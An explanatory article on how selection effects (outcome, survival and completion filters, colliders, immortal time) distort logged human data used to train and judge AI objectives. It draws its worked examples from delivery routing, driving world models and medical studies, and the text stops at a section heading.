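# Selection effects in logged human data used to learn and judge AI objectives

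## How records of human behaviour become goals and yardsticks for AI

Logged data are existing records of behaviour and outcomes that people and machines left behind during ordinary activity, or that researchers gathered for an earlier study. Examples include trips on a navigation app, hospital charts, product reviews and the edit history of a software project. AI developers use these records to teach a system what to aim for or how to act, and to judge how well it does.

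The records seldom cover everything that happened. They leave out failed attempts and people who died or quit, and some cases have no known outcome. Any rule or process that determines which records remain is a filter, whether or not someone chose it. If the missing records differ from the remaining ones, a conclusion that holds for the remaining ones can be wrong about the behaviour as a whole. Statisticians call this a selection effect, or selection bias.

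### Learning from records and judging by them

An objective, or reward function, is a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour, and developers train a system to score well on it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward function defines what a system should do, and the learning algorithm determines how to do it.

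Writing a good objective by hand is hard. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) give the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might reward the car for bringing its speed closer to that of the traffic, but would also need terms for the gaps in front and behind, and would have to balance them all. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the objective that would best explain a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and human actions that developers want a system to learn from. Arora and Doshi point out that many objectives fit the same behaviour, including one that gives every outcome a score of zero, so the method needs further assumptions, usually that the demonstrator was acting optimally. It still works well enough for commercial use. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023)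 describes a system that learned from users' trips how to score stretches of road, which raised the share of routes predicted exactly right by 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers.

Imitation learning trains a system to choose the actions that demonstrators chose in the same situations, without first identifying an objective. Offline reinforcement learning starts with a specified objective and uses a fixed set of logged data, with no new trials, to look for a better policy. Developers can also use the scores that people give to products or answers as the objective to maximise.

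Evaluators use similar data to judge AI systems. A human baseline is a measurement of how people perform a task, used as the standard for an AI system. When the real outcome is already known, such as whether a patient recovered, evaluators can compare a model's prediction with it. Productivity studies compare how much people get done with and without an AI tool.

### One delivery route, from the van to the data set

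In 2021 Amazon released records of its drivers' routes for a public contest it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The dataset, described in *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022), contains 9,184 routes from 2018 in five American metropolitan areas, 6,112 for training and 3,072 for evaluation. Entrants had to predict the order in which an experienced driver would visit the stops, rather than the quickest order. Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), who won the contest with *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, found that across 1,107 routes the drivers' orders took 12.9% longer on average than the quickest ones. The routes therefore reflected something besides travel time, which came from either the drivers or the Amazon planning software that had proposed the routes, and the contest's models had to learn it from the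 records.

Some of what happens on a route is never recorded. Amazon's files hold the order of the stops, the estimated travel times between them, and the size and delivery status of each package. They have no field for a near miss, or for the reason a driver left a street and came back to it later. Zhang and Xiao (2025), in *Deciphering Delivery Rider Mobility*, had much less complete records of 79,648 delivery runs in Beijing by riders for the platform Ele.me. Each run begins when the platform assigns the orders and ends at the last drop-off, so the travel before and after is absent. Zhang and Xiao also lacked the riders' GPS traces, so they filled in the path between stops with the cycling route that a navigation service suggested. Any preferences inferred from those paths would partly reflect the service's routing method rather than the riders' choices.

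A driver may also abandon a route, leaving an incomplete record that is easy to discard. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) lists incomplete records and records with conflicting labels among those that machine-learning practitioners may discard. A crash also cuts the record short, because the van never reaches the remaining stops, so there is no full sequence to learn from.

People then filter the data before using it. Amazon graded each training route on dimensions that included driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity, but did not publish the exact criteria. It rated 2,718 routes high, 3,292 medium and 102 low. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2022) left the 102 low-rated routes out of training because the evaluation set held only high-quality routes. That was a sensible way to try to win the contest,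 but it also made the training data more like the test data. A good score showed that a model could reproduce approved routes, and gave no evidence about how it would do on a day when things went badly. Researchers still use the Amazon routes for both training and testing. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) recovers drivers' decision rules from one part of the data and tests them on the other. Google's project had the same structure on a larger scale. It removed trips with loops, poor GPS or unusual length, and divided the rest into about 110 million routes for training and 10 million for evaluation. Because it took trips only from users who had navigation switched on, neither set includes commuters who know the way and never open the app.

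Even a record that is kept may lack an outcome. A package with the status "delivery attempted" may have reached its customer the next day, or never. Statisticians call an outcome censored when they know only that the event had not happened by the time observation stopped. In courts and banks, an earlier decision often determines whether anyone can observe the outcome, a problem known as selective labels. The logged outcome can also be false. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026) examines delivery agents who enter made-up reasons for failed deliveries.

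### Outcome, survival and completion

Three kinds of filter act on such a route. An outcome filter keeps records according to how well things turned out, as Amazon's quality grades did for the evaluation set. A survival filter keeps only the people or situations that lasted long enough to be recorded. A completion filter keeps only the tasks that somebody finished. The contest had a completion filter too, since Cook and colleagues report that the final scoring used only routes with no undelivered packages. Of the 2,718 high-rated training routes, 1,107 also met that condition.

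A single event, such as a crash, can trigger the quality, completion and survival filters together, but the filters differ in what data they leave. Rejected low-quality records often still exist, and researchers can restore them. An unfinished task usually leaves a partial record, and the time someone spent before giving up is informative. People who die or leave produce no further data. Medical research has a related and especially deceptive problem called immortal time, in which the way researchers define a group guarantees that its members survived for some period.

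Filtering can be useful because a robot should not copy a demonstrator's fumbles. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, treats selecting demonstrations as an ordinary step and describes one method, CUPID, that estimates how much each demonstration helps or harms the robot's performance and drops the harmful ones. Filtering becomes a problem when the system, or the person evaluating it, needs to know what happens after a fumble and the data contain no examples of one.

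Driving logs seldom contain crashes because drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts in time, so a dangerous moment in the log nearly always ends well. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested how this affects world models, which generate video of how a traffic scene will continue. The researchers took 100 scenes that had ended in a real collision and started each model half a second before impact. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, produced the collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes. In the rest, the car braked, contrary to its prescribed path, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, or a van in the way vanished. A third model, which the researchers had trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, produced the collision in 86% of the scenes.

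The filter may not account for that whole gap. The third model also had a training objective that emphasised other road users, and its accident videos came from the same collection as the test scenes. But it produced a false collision in only 8% of uneventful clips from that collection, so it was not simply predicting a crash whenever it was given footage of that kind. Errors in such a model's predictions matter because a planner can use them to compare actions. In trials with a pedestrian dummy, a planner using Vista chose to brake at 30% of the moments when the dummy was already crossing, compared with 100% when it used the new model.

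### What a filter does to the numbers

A little notation makes the problem exact. Let the selection indicator S equal 1 for a record that someone kept and 0 for one that is gone. A researcher usually wants P(behaviour), the probability of some behaviour among everyone. The data show P(behaviour given S = 1), its probability among the records kept. The two are related by Bayes's rule:

P(behaviour given S = 1) = P(behaviour) × P(S = 1 given behaviour) / P(S = 1)

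They agree only if a record of that behaviour has the same chance of being kept as records in general.

Suppose a firm logs 400 delivery rounds, half of them easy and half hard. On each kind, half the drivers drive fast and half drive carefully. The firm keeps only the rounds that were finished on time, and every driver finishes on time except the careful ones on hard rounds.

| | Easy round | Hard round |
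|---|---|---|
| Fast driving | 100 of 100 kept | 100 of 100 kept |
| Careful driving | 100 of 100 kept | 0 of 100 kept |

Half of the drivers drive fast, but two thirds of those in the kept records do. Every hard round in those records also had a fast driver, a pattern that did not exist before records were dropped. A system trained on this log would learn that people speed when the work is hard.

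The second distortion comes from a collider, a variable that two others both affect. In the delivery example the arrows of cause and effect run like this:

fast driving → finished on time ← easy round

Speed and difficulty are unrelated across all rounds but become associated when the data include only rounds that finished on time. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* notes that filtering on a consequence of the collider (here, finishing on time), such as a bonus for punctuality, can have the same effect.

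Confounding has its arrows the other way round. It is a misleading association that arises because a third factor affects both the action and the outcome. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, imagine a study in which people who own more bookshelves have healthier gums:

bookshelves ← wealth and education → healthy gums

Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* that failing to hold a confounder constant can cause bias, whereas with a collider, holding it constant can cause bias. Filtering the data on a collider holds it constant before the analysis begins.

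Some filters do less damage. Kundu, Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data*, work out when the link between a disease D and a set of predictors Z comes through intact in a standard model (logistic regression). The test is a ratio:

r(Z) = P(S = 1 given D = 1, Z) / P(S = 1 given D = 0, Z)

If sick people are, say, three times as likely as healthy people to enter the records, and that ratio is the same at every value of Z, the estimated effects of the predictors are right and only the overall rate of disease is wrong. If the ratio changes with Z, at least some of the estimated effects are wrong too.

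More data of the same kind cannot help. With 400 million rounds in place of 400, the kept share of fast drivers would still be two thirds, only with a smaller margin of error around it. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, show this happening with real surveys. A survey of Facebook users drew about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 it overestimated first-dose vaccination among American adults by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited with more care, stayed close to the official count. The error of a sample average breaks down exactly:

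error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the population size, n the sample size, σ the spread of the answers, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and whether it was recorded. In a simple random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 1/√N, so in a large population it is tiny whatever the sample size. A filter can keep ρ well away from zero, and then the error depends on the share of the population sampled, not on the number of records. Bradley and colleagues calculate that, for April 2021, the Facebook survey was worth less than a random sample of ten people.

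### Reweighting the records that remain

The standard correction is inverse probability weighting, which gives each kept record a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability that it was kept, so records less likely to be kept count more. Suppose the firm had kept a random one in ten of the careful drivers' hard rounds. The log would hold 10 such records, each with a weight of 10, and together they would count as the original 100. The weighted share of fast drivers would return to one half, and the false link between speed and difficulty would disappear.

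This requires knowing p, which analysts cannot work out from the kept records alone. Kundu and colleagues estimate it with outside information, such as a random sample of the same population. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* notes that the necessary information about the missing people is often unavailable. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* warns that analysts generally cannot prove they have overcome collider bias, and recommends comparing the sample with the target population and checking how conclusions change under other plausible filters.

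The method fails when p is zero. In the original table no careful driver's hard round survived, so there is no record to weight, and the weight itself, 1/0, is undefined. Igelström and colleagues call the equivalent gap in studies of treatment a structural positivity violation. Some kinds of patient could never have received the drug, so no data exist on what it would have done for them. Researchers can only collect the missing kind of record, as the driving researchers did with accident videos, or assume something about it.

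### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A case report can establish that a filter misled a real analysis at least once, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens. Theory shows what a filter must do if certain assumptions hold, but not whether they do. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true objective and can measure the error, but only for that simulated world. Observational studies use the records that people actually rely on, but they require assumptions about the missing records that the available ones cannot confirm. Benchmark measurement can show how far a human baseline moves when evaluators count failures as well as successes.

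A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, which on average balances every other cause of the outcome, including unknown ones. This removes confounding at the start. Bashir and colleagues caution that drop-out and missing data can still cause problems afterwards. Randomisation also applies only to people who agreed to take part.

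## Case reports from medicine: time in which the treated could not have died

People could have died during immortal time, but if they had, the researchers would have counted them in a different group or left them out.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease that kills 10% of those still alive each month. Half of them, chosen at random, are booked for a useless operation at month 3. By then 271 patients have died, including about 136 who had a booking. The remaining 364 or so with a booking have the operation. After a year, 282 of the 1,000 are alive, so true one-year survival is 28%, with or without a booking.

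An analyst working from the hospital's records sees only who had the operation and when each patient died, and so counts the 136 patients who died waiting for it as "no surgery".

| | Counted as surgery | Counted as no surgery | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 364 | 636 | 1,000 |
| Deaths before month 3 | 0 | 271 | 271 |
| Alive at month 12 | 141 | 141 | 282 |
| One-year survival | 39% | 22% | 28% |

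The surgery group has no deaths in its first three months because anyone who died then could not join it. Those deaths count toward the no-surgery group, in addition to its own. This makes a useless operation seem to raise one-year survival from 22% to 39%.

Death rates make the error easier to correct. Each month that a patient begins alive counts as one patient-month. Over the year, the surgery group has 223 deaths in 3,327 patient-months, or 6.7% a month, and the no-surgery group has 494 in 3,850, or 12.8%. But 1,094 of the surgery group's patient-months came before the operation. Moving them to the no-surgery group, where they belong, makes both rates 10%. Deleting them is not enough, because the no-surgery rate would stay at 12.8%. Statisticians call the correct method a time-varying analysis because a patient's status changes on the day treatment starts.

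Wang, Peduzzi and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Methods for Accommodating Immortal Time*, tested these ways of counting on simulated patients whose treatment raised the death rate by about 65%. When three quarters of patients were due to start treatment at some point, counting them as treated from the outset made the treatment seem to cut the death rate by nearly 60%. Deleting the immortal time still made it seem to cut the rate by nearly 20%. The time-varying analysis recovered the true effect almost exactly.

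### Later events that decide who is in a group

Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, describe two routes by which immortal time gets into a study. On one, researchers use later events to decide who is eligible. A study of knee replacement compared patients who had one knee replaced with patients who had both done in stages, and included only those who supplied follow-up data 12 months after surgery. Everyone in the analysis therefore had to be alive and in touch at 12 months. If the type of operation affects who responds, and so does something that also affects recovery, such as persistent pain, then responding is a collider:

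type of operation → responded at 12 months ← persistent pain

On the other route, researchers use later events to decide which group a person belongs to. Older people with lung cancer may wait up to six months after diagnosis for surgery. An analyst who looks ahead and puts everyone who had surgery by then into the surgery group gives that group up to six months in which nobody can die, as in the example of the useless operation. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (2025) works through the same problem with Nobel Prize winners, and classes it as confounding. Staying alive until the award is a cause both of winning and of a long life:

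won the prize ← alive at the award → long life

Adjusting for a person's age or health at the start of the study does not remove this, because the common cause comes later.

Hansford and colleagues also describe a related error in studies of prevalent users, people who were already taking a treatment when follow-up began. Suppose a drug causes heart attacks mostly in the first year of use, among the people most prone to them. A study that enrols people who have taken it for five years will record few heart attacks, because the most prone have already died or stopped taking the drug. *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* (Fu, 2023) attributes immortal time to starting follow-up before treatment is settled, and prevalent-user bias to starting it afterwards.

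### Heart transplants and Oscar winners

William Farr described this error as early as 1843, when he explained why bishops seemed to live longer than curates and generals longer than lieutenants (Sylvestre, Huszti and Hanley, 2006, *Do Oscar Winners Live Longer than Less Successful Peers?*). Becoming a bishop takes years, so curates who die young never become bishops. If a data set defines expert demonstrators by length of service, the experts are likewise guaranteed to have survived long enough to qualify.

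Early heart surgeons made the same mistake when the stakes were higher. Christiaan Barnard had performed the first human heart transplant in 1967, and in August 1969 Time's *Transplants* reported his case for continuing. Five patients had survived an average of 220 days after the operation, while patients in Cape Town and at Stanford who died because no donor became available had survived an average of 30. Barnard called this "an improvement of about 600%". The comparison was biased because patients had to live until a donor heart became available to enter the first group, and the second group consisted of those who died before one did.

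*Nonparametric Tests of Independence for Censored Data* (Brown, Hollander and Korwar, 1973) reports that teams at Baylor University and Stanford published similar comparisons. Both teams concluded that transplants lengthened life, but the Baylor team stopped performing them because it decided the extra time was not worth the cost and trauma. The statistician Mitchell Gail then pointed out that both teams had compared transplant patients with candidates who died before a donor heart became available. Other statisticians re-analysed the Stanford records up to March 1973 and found that patients survived about as well after a transplant as candidates had before one. They could not say whether the operation prolonged life, because they had too little long-term data on candidates without a transplant.

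Wang and colleagues reanalysed the Stanford data with modern methods. Of 103 candidates, 69 received a heart. The results are hazard ratios, which here compare the death rates of two groups among patients still alive. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.5 means half the rate. Counting the 69 as transplant patients from the day they joined the programme gave a hazard ratio of 0.19, an apparent 81% reduction in the death rate. The time-varying analysis gave 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.51 to 1.66. This removes the evidence of a large benefit, but a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

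The best-known case outside medicine began in 2001, when Redelmeier and Singh reported that Oscar-winning actors lived 3.9 years longer than never-nominated performers of the same sex and similar age who had appeared in the same films. They studied 235 winners, 887 of these co-stars, and 527 nominees who never won. Their main analysis counted winners as winners from birth. Sylvestre and colleagues point out that two winners were over 79 when they won, and that 145 non-winners had died by age 65, when 15 of the winners had not yet won.

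Sylvestre and colleagues' re-analysis, on slightly updated data, counted performers as winners only after they had won. Winners' survival advantage fell to 1.0 years over other nominees and 0.7 over co-stars, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. To measure the effect of immortal time alone, they also assigned imaginary Oscars at random, with realistic timing. Under the flawed method, the imaginary winners appeared to live 0.8 years longer than other nominees and 1.7 years longer than co-stars. So immortal time probably accounts for only part of the original gap. The new analysis also adjusted for sex and year of birth, which the headline figure had not.

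*Long-term mortality of academy award winning actors and actresses* (2022) followed more than 2,000 performers and again found that winners lived longer, this time by about five years. It presents the award as a predictor of longer life but does not claim that winning is the cause.

Sometimes the result is odd enough to reveal the error. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (2024) describes a study that used skin cancer as a marker of sun exposure and found that people diagnosed with it had fewer heart attacks and a lower risk of death from any cause. The comparison was biased because people had to live long enough to be diagnosed.

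### The same patients, analysed twice

A wrong answer is harder to spot when it is plausible, and the best check is a randomised trial. When there isn't one, researchers can use target trial emulation, in which they design an analysis of logged data to copy, step by step, the trial that would answer the question. In the four cases below, researchers ran both a naive analysis and an emulation on the same records. The figures are hazard ratios, with 95% confidence intervals where the sources give usable ones.

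| Comparison | Naive analysis | Emulated trial | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT2 chemotherapy for ovarian cancer | 0.56 (0.49–0.64) | 1.12 (0.96–1.28) | Compatible with the emulation |
| Shorter rather than full course of chemotherapy for colon cancer (CAPOX patients) | 3.33 (1.04–10.65) | 0.96 (0.43–2.14) | 0.96 (0.85–1.08) |
| Early rather than late start of dialysis | 1.46 | 0.96 (0.94–0.99) | 1.04 (0.83–1.30) |
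| Immune side effects rather than none, in urothelial cancer | 0.41 (0.26–0.65) | 0.90 (0.62–1.30) | None |

The LOT2 figures come from Kuehne and colleagues, whose work Hansford and colleagues describe. Kuehne and colleagues deliberately analyzed one dataset with several designs, some of them flawed, to see how much the estimate would change. The naive design made a treatment with no visible benefit seem to cut the hazard by 44%.

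In the colon cancer case, the bias made a shorter course of chemotherapy look harmful. Boyne, Cheung and colleagues (2021), in *Association of a Shortened Duration of Adjuvant Chemotherapy With Overall Survival*, studied 485 patients in Alberta who had chemotherapy after surgery and compared courses of three to five months with the full six. The naive analysis grouped patients by how much chemotherapy they had completed, so anyone who died in the fourth month counted as a short-course patient, while everyone in the six-month group had survived six months. Among patients on the drug combination CAPOX, a shorter course seemed to triple the death rate. A doctor who believed that figure would have kept patients on chemotherapy months longer with no clear gain in survival.

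Boyne and colleagues then removed other differences between their two analyses, such as how each handled side effects during treatment. The gap remained, so they concluded that immortal time was probably the main cause. The exact match between the emulation and the trial, both at 0.96, is partly luck, because the whole cohort had only 90 deaths and the emulation's interval runs from less than half the death rate to more than double.

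The same problem appeared across the literature on when to start dialysis. As Fu recounts, nearly every observational study had found that patients who started late lived longer, and then a randomised trial found no difference. Patients had to survive long enough to start late, so the late group excluded anyone who died before then. When researchers reproduced the flawed designs on one set of data, they got results similar to those of the earlier studies.

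Researchers cannot randomly assign a side effect, so there is no randomised trial to check the urothelial cancer case against. Pichler, Fritz and colleagues (2024), in *Target trial emulation to evaluate the effect of immune-related adverse events*, followed 335 patients on immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack a tumour. Earlier studies had found that patients whose immune system also attacked healthy tissue lived longer, which suggested that this side effect showed the drug was working. Of the 335 patients, 122 had such a reaction, half of them three months or more after starting treatment. A patient who died in the third week had little time to develop one. A time-varying analysis gave a hazard ratio for death of 1.10 and, like the target trial emulation, found no link strong enough to detect in a sample of this size.

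Hormone therapy is the standard example of prevalent-user bias. In 1996 Grodstein and colleagues compared postmenopausal women taking it with those who were not, and found less heart disease among the users. A later randomised trial found more heart disease among women assigned to start it. Hernán and colleagues then used Grodstein's data to compare women just starting therapy with women not starting it, and also found a raised risk. Women whom the therapy harmed early were less likely to be in the study as current users, so the original comparison included few of them.

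Correcting for the time in which treated patients could not have died does not always overturn a result. *Methodological biases in observational hospital studies of COVID-19 treatment effectiveness* (Martinuka, Hazard and colleagues, 2024) analysed 478 patients in a Barcelona hospital, some of whom received a treatment labelled "X". The naive hazard ratio for death in hospital was 0.66. Trial emulation gave 0.68, which was no longer statistically significant, and a time-varying analysis gave 0.79. The two corrected figures measure slightly different effects, because the emulation estimated the effect of treatment in the first two days and the time-varying analysis estimated the effect of treatment at any point.

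Hansford and colleagues cite a review by Yaacoub and colleagues of 200 observational drug studies, over 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias caused by a misaligned starting point. Fu cites another review, in which 57% of studies had immortal time bias and 44% had prevalent-user bias. Even researchers who try to avoid prevalent-user bias often leave their timing unclear. *New-user and prevalent-user designs and the definition of study time origin* (2021) looked at 36 studies that reported enrolling only new users in both groups, and just 53% reported that eligibility, treatment and follow-up began together in both. These reviews measure how often designs were flawed, not how often results were wrong, and Hansford and colleagues warn that the size and direction of the error are hard to predict in any one study.

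### Starting the clock in the right place

The general fix is to choose a time zero at which eligibility, assignment to a group and the start of follow-up should coincide. They coincide by design in a randomised trial, but analysts of logged data have to choose the moment themselves, including researchers who learn treatment policies from the records of patients with sepsis. Fu recommends first writing a protocol for the trial one would ideally have run, including who may enter, what each group does and when follow-up starts, and then matching the data to it. Eligibility must not depend on anything that happens after time zero.

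This is easiest when the question is which of two drugs to start, because every patient has a first prescription. Researchers can also exclude prevalent users by requiring that nobody took either drug for some months before. It is harder when one group never starts a drug. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* (2026) points out that doctors start older patients on statins at widely varying times, so there is often no single moment at which starters and non-starters were both candidates for the drug. *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* (2026) stresses that the timing has to match across the whole cohort as well as within each group, so choosing a sensible start for each group separately is not enough.

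Landmark analysis picks a fixed date, groups patients by their treatment status on that date, and follows only those still alive and under observation. With a landmark just after the useless operation at month 3, the analyst compares about 364 patients who have had it with about 364 who have not, and 39% of each group are alive at month 12. This removes the false benefit, but it also excludes the 271 patients who died before the landmark, so the result applies only to patients who survive three months. The share of patients excluded can be much larger. Wang and colleagues cite a study of heart defibrillators in dialysis patients who had suffered a cardiac arrest, in which only 7,853 of 30,230 patients were still alive at the landmark, 30 days after admission.

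The result of a landmark analysis also depends on the date chosen. In the Stanford transplant data, landmarks at 20, 40 and 60 days gave hazard ratios of 1.36, 0.91 and 0.62, all with wide margins of error. In the simulated setting where the true increase in the death rate was about 65%, a landmark analysis estimated it at about 40%. Still, a large real effect can remain after the correction. *Quantifying the Treatment Effect of Kidney Transplantation Relative to Dialysis* estimated that a transplant gave Swedish patients on the waiting list an extra 13.8 years of life, and landmark analyses reduced the estimate to between 9.1 and 9.9 years.

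Sequential trials keep more of the data. The analyst starts a new imaginary trial every week or month, enrols everyone who is still eligible, compares those who begin treatment in that period with those who do not, and pools the results. One person can serve as a control in several trials and as a treated patient in a later one. Pichler and colleagues ran 191 of these trials, one for each week of follow-up. An earlier study of statins had found that people who took them for more than four years had 77% lower odds of lung cancer than non-users, but it grouped people by how long they ended up taking the drug and included people who were already taking it when follow-up began. Dickerman and colleagues instead compared starters with non-starters in a sequence of trials and found a hazard ratio for cancer of 1.02, in line with randomised trials.

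Controls in a sequential trial may start treatment later. To estimate what happens to people who stay untreated, the analyst has to stop following those controls when they start treatment and correct for their removal.

### One patient, two copies

On the day of diagnosis, nobody can tell from the records which patients will have surgery within six months, so each patient's records fit more than one treatment strategy. Clone-censor-weight handles this by entering a copy of each patient under every strategy that fits their records at that point.

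Suppose a patient from the opening example has the useless operation at month 3 and dies in month 8. The analyst makes two copies of this patient at month 0 and assigns one to "operation at month 3" and the other to "no operation". Both count as alive for the first three months. At month 3 the second copy no longer matches its strategy, so the analyst censors it. The first copy stays, and its death in month 8 counts in the surgery arm.

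If the patient had died in month 2, each arm would have recorded the death of its copy. All 271 early deaths now appear in both arms, whereas the naive analysis counted them all under "no surgery".

The last step is inverse probability weighting. Each arm has 729 living copies at month 3 and loses half of them to censoring. Each copy had a one-half chance of staying, so those that remain get a weight of 2, and the death in month 8 counts as two. At month 12 each arm has 141 survivors with a weight of 2, which represent 282 of the original 1,000. Survival is 28% in both arms, which is correct.

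The weights were easy to work out because a coin toss decided who had the operation. In a hospital, doctors decide, and the analyst has to estimate each patient's chance of staying from the records. Boyne and colleagues used factors including age, tumour stage, other illnesses, earlier doses and side effects. If the records omit something that affected both the decision and survival, the weights will be wrong.

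The method also needs a sensible grace period, the window in which treatment may begin. Wang and colleagues found that it did poorly in their simulations, where patients could start treatment at any time and there was no natural window. The simulated treatment increased the death rate by 65%, but the method estimated an increase of between 27% and 34%, depending on the window they chose.

None of these repairs removes confounding. Even when time zero is set correctly, starters and non-starters can differ in ways that affect how long they live. Doctors may put off statins in frail patients, for example, and frail patients die sooner with or without them. Hansford and colleagues suggest comparing two drugs where possible, instead of a drug and nothing, because the patients who receive them are likely to be more alike. In Pichler's study, 60% of the patients who had immune side effects were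 fully active when treatment began, compared with 46% of the others. The emulation had to adjust for that separately, and could adjust only for differences that the hospitals had recorded.

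## Case reports from medicine: associations created by who gets into the sample

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain had too few tests for everyone, so until late April 2020 it gave priority to health workers and people ill enough to need hospital care. Griffith, Morris and colleagues use this policy in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* to show how a collider can mislead researchers.

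Suppose 10,000 people catch the virus. 1,000 of them are health workers, and 10% of people become severely ill whatever their job. Every health worker who is infected gets a test, but other people get one only if they are severely ill.

| | Infected | Severely ill | Tested | Severe share, all infected | Severe share, tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
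| Everyone else | 9,000 | 900 | 900 | 10% | 100% |

A researcher who has only the test records will conclude that health work protects people from severe illness. In fact the job makes no difference, and the pattern comes entirely from who got a test:

health worker → got a test ← severely ill

The same filter could hide a real danger to health workers. They may be exposed to more of the virus and so become sicker, but even if their risk were 20%, the records would show 20% for them and 100% for everyone else. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, reports that early COVID-19 studies did make health work look protective for this reason.

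A less strict filter has a similar effect. If 5% of the mildly ill people outside health care had also been tested, the records would include 405 of them alongside the 900 severe cases. Severe cases would make up 69% of that group's records, still far above 10%.

### Gallbladders and diabetes

Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, gave the classic statement of the problem in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). He pointed out that an experimenter divides animals into groups before anything happens to them, whereas someone studying hospital records forms the groups after the diseases have developed. Some doctors of the time were removing gallbladders to treat diabetes because they thought gallbladder disease and diabetes were related. Berkson showed that hospital records could show such a link even if the diseases were unrelated,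 since each disease gives a person a separate reason to be in hospital.

In *Jumping to Conclusions*, Downey works through a simplified version. In a population of one million, 1% have diabetes and 3% have an inflamed gallbladder, and neither disease affects the other. A person with only one disease has a 5% chance of appearing in the hospital's records, and a person with neither has a 1% chance. Someone with both has a 9.75% chance, because either disease may bring them in.

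In the whole population, 3% of people have an inflamed gallbladder whether or not they have diabetes. In the hospital, 29 of 514 diabetics have one (5.7%), compared with 1,485 of 11,088 other patients (13.4%). Patients without diabetes are usually in the hospital for some other reason, often an inflamed gallbladder.

Doctors worried that this argument undermined the hospital studies linking smoking to lung cancer. In 1954, Kraus replied in *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association Between a Characteristic* that it did not. Kraus argued that smoking may cause a disease, but a smoker and a non-smoker with the same lung cancer are equally likely to go to hospital. If so, smoking affects who enters the sample only through the disease, and studying hospital patients will not create a false link between the two.

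Kraus reasoned correctly from that assumption, but applied it to any characteristic that is not itself a disease, including occupation. In 2020, occupation alone could get someone tested. A characteristic can also show a spurious association without affecting who is selected. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, define selection bias as conditioning on a common effect of two variables, where one is the exposure or a cause of it, and the other is the outcome or a cause of it. For example, if health workers smoke more or less than other people, smoking rates will differ between tested and untested people even though nobody is tested because they smoke.

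### Which way the bias runs

The direction depends on how the two causes combine to bring people into the sample. An odds ratio compares the odds of one condition in people with and without another, and a value of 1 means no association. Selection changes it by a fixed factor:

odds ratio in sample = odds ratio in population × (s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁)

Here s₁₁ is the chance that a person with both conditions enters the sample, s₀₀ the chance for a person with neither, and s₁₀ and s₀₁ the chances for people with only the first or only the second.

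Suppose one condition doubles the chance of selection and the other triples it. If having both multiplies the chance by six, the factor is 1 and selection leaves the odds ratio unchanged. If having both multiplies it by more than six, the sample shows a spurious positive association, and if by less, a spurious negative one. In Downey's hospital the factor is (9.75% × 1%) / (5% × 5%), or 0.39. In the COVID-19 example it is zero, because mildly ill people outside health care had no chance of being tested.

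Igelström and colleagues describe Berkson's bias as creating false negative associations, but in real hospital data the false associations can be positive or negative. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, reported one of the first tests of the bias, more than thirty years after Berkson's paper. The test used household interviews with 2,784 people, 257 of whom had been in hospital in the previous six months. The percentages below, calculated from Sackett's counts, are the shares of each group who had been in hospital.

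| Pair of conditions | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Odds ratio, everyone | Odds ratio, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory disease; disease of bones and joints | 29% | 7% | 10% | 9% | 1.06 | 4.06 |
| Allergic or metabolic disease; fatigue | 8% | 15% | 21% | 8% | 1.89 | 0.37 |

People with both respiratory and joint disease went to hospital far more often than expected from the rates for each disease separately, so two nearly unrelated diseases appeared strongly linked among hospital patients. For the second pair of diseases, a positive association became negative, but this is weaker evidence because it depends on a single hospital patient who had both conditions.

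The choice of comparison group can also reverse a result. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes work by Krumkamp and colleagues on malaria and salmonella in children at hospital. When they compared children who had salmonella with uninfected children, malaria seemed to protect against salmonella (odds ratio 0.4). When they compared them with children who had other bacterial infections, malaria seemed to raise the risk (odds ratio 1.9). Other evidence suggests that malaria does make salmonella infection more likely.

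### UK Biobank and a blood-pressure drug

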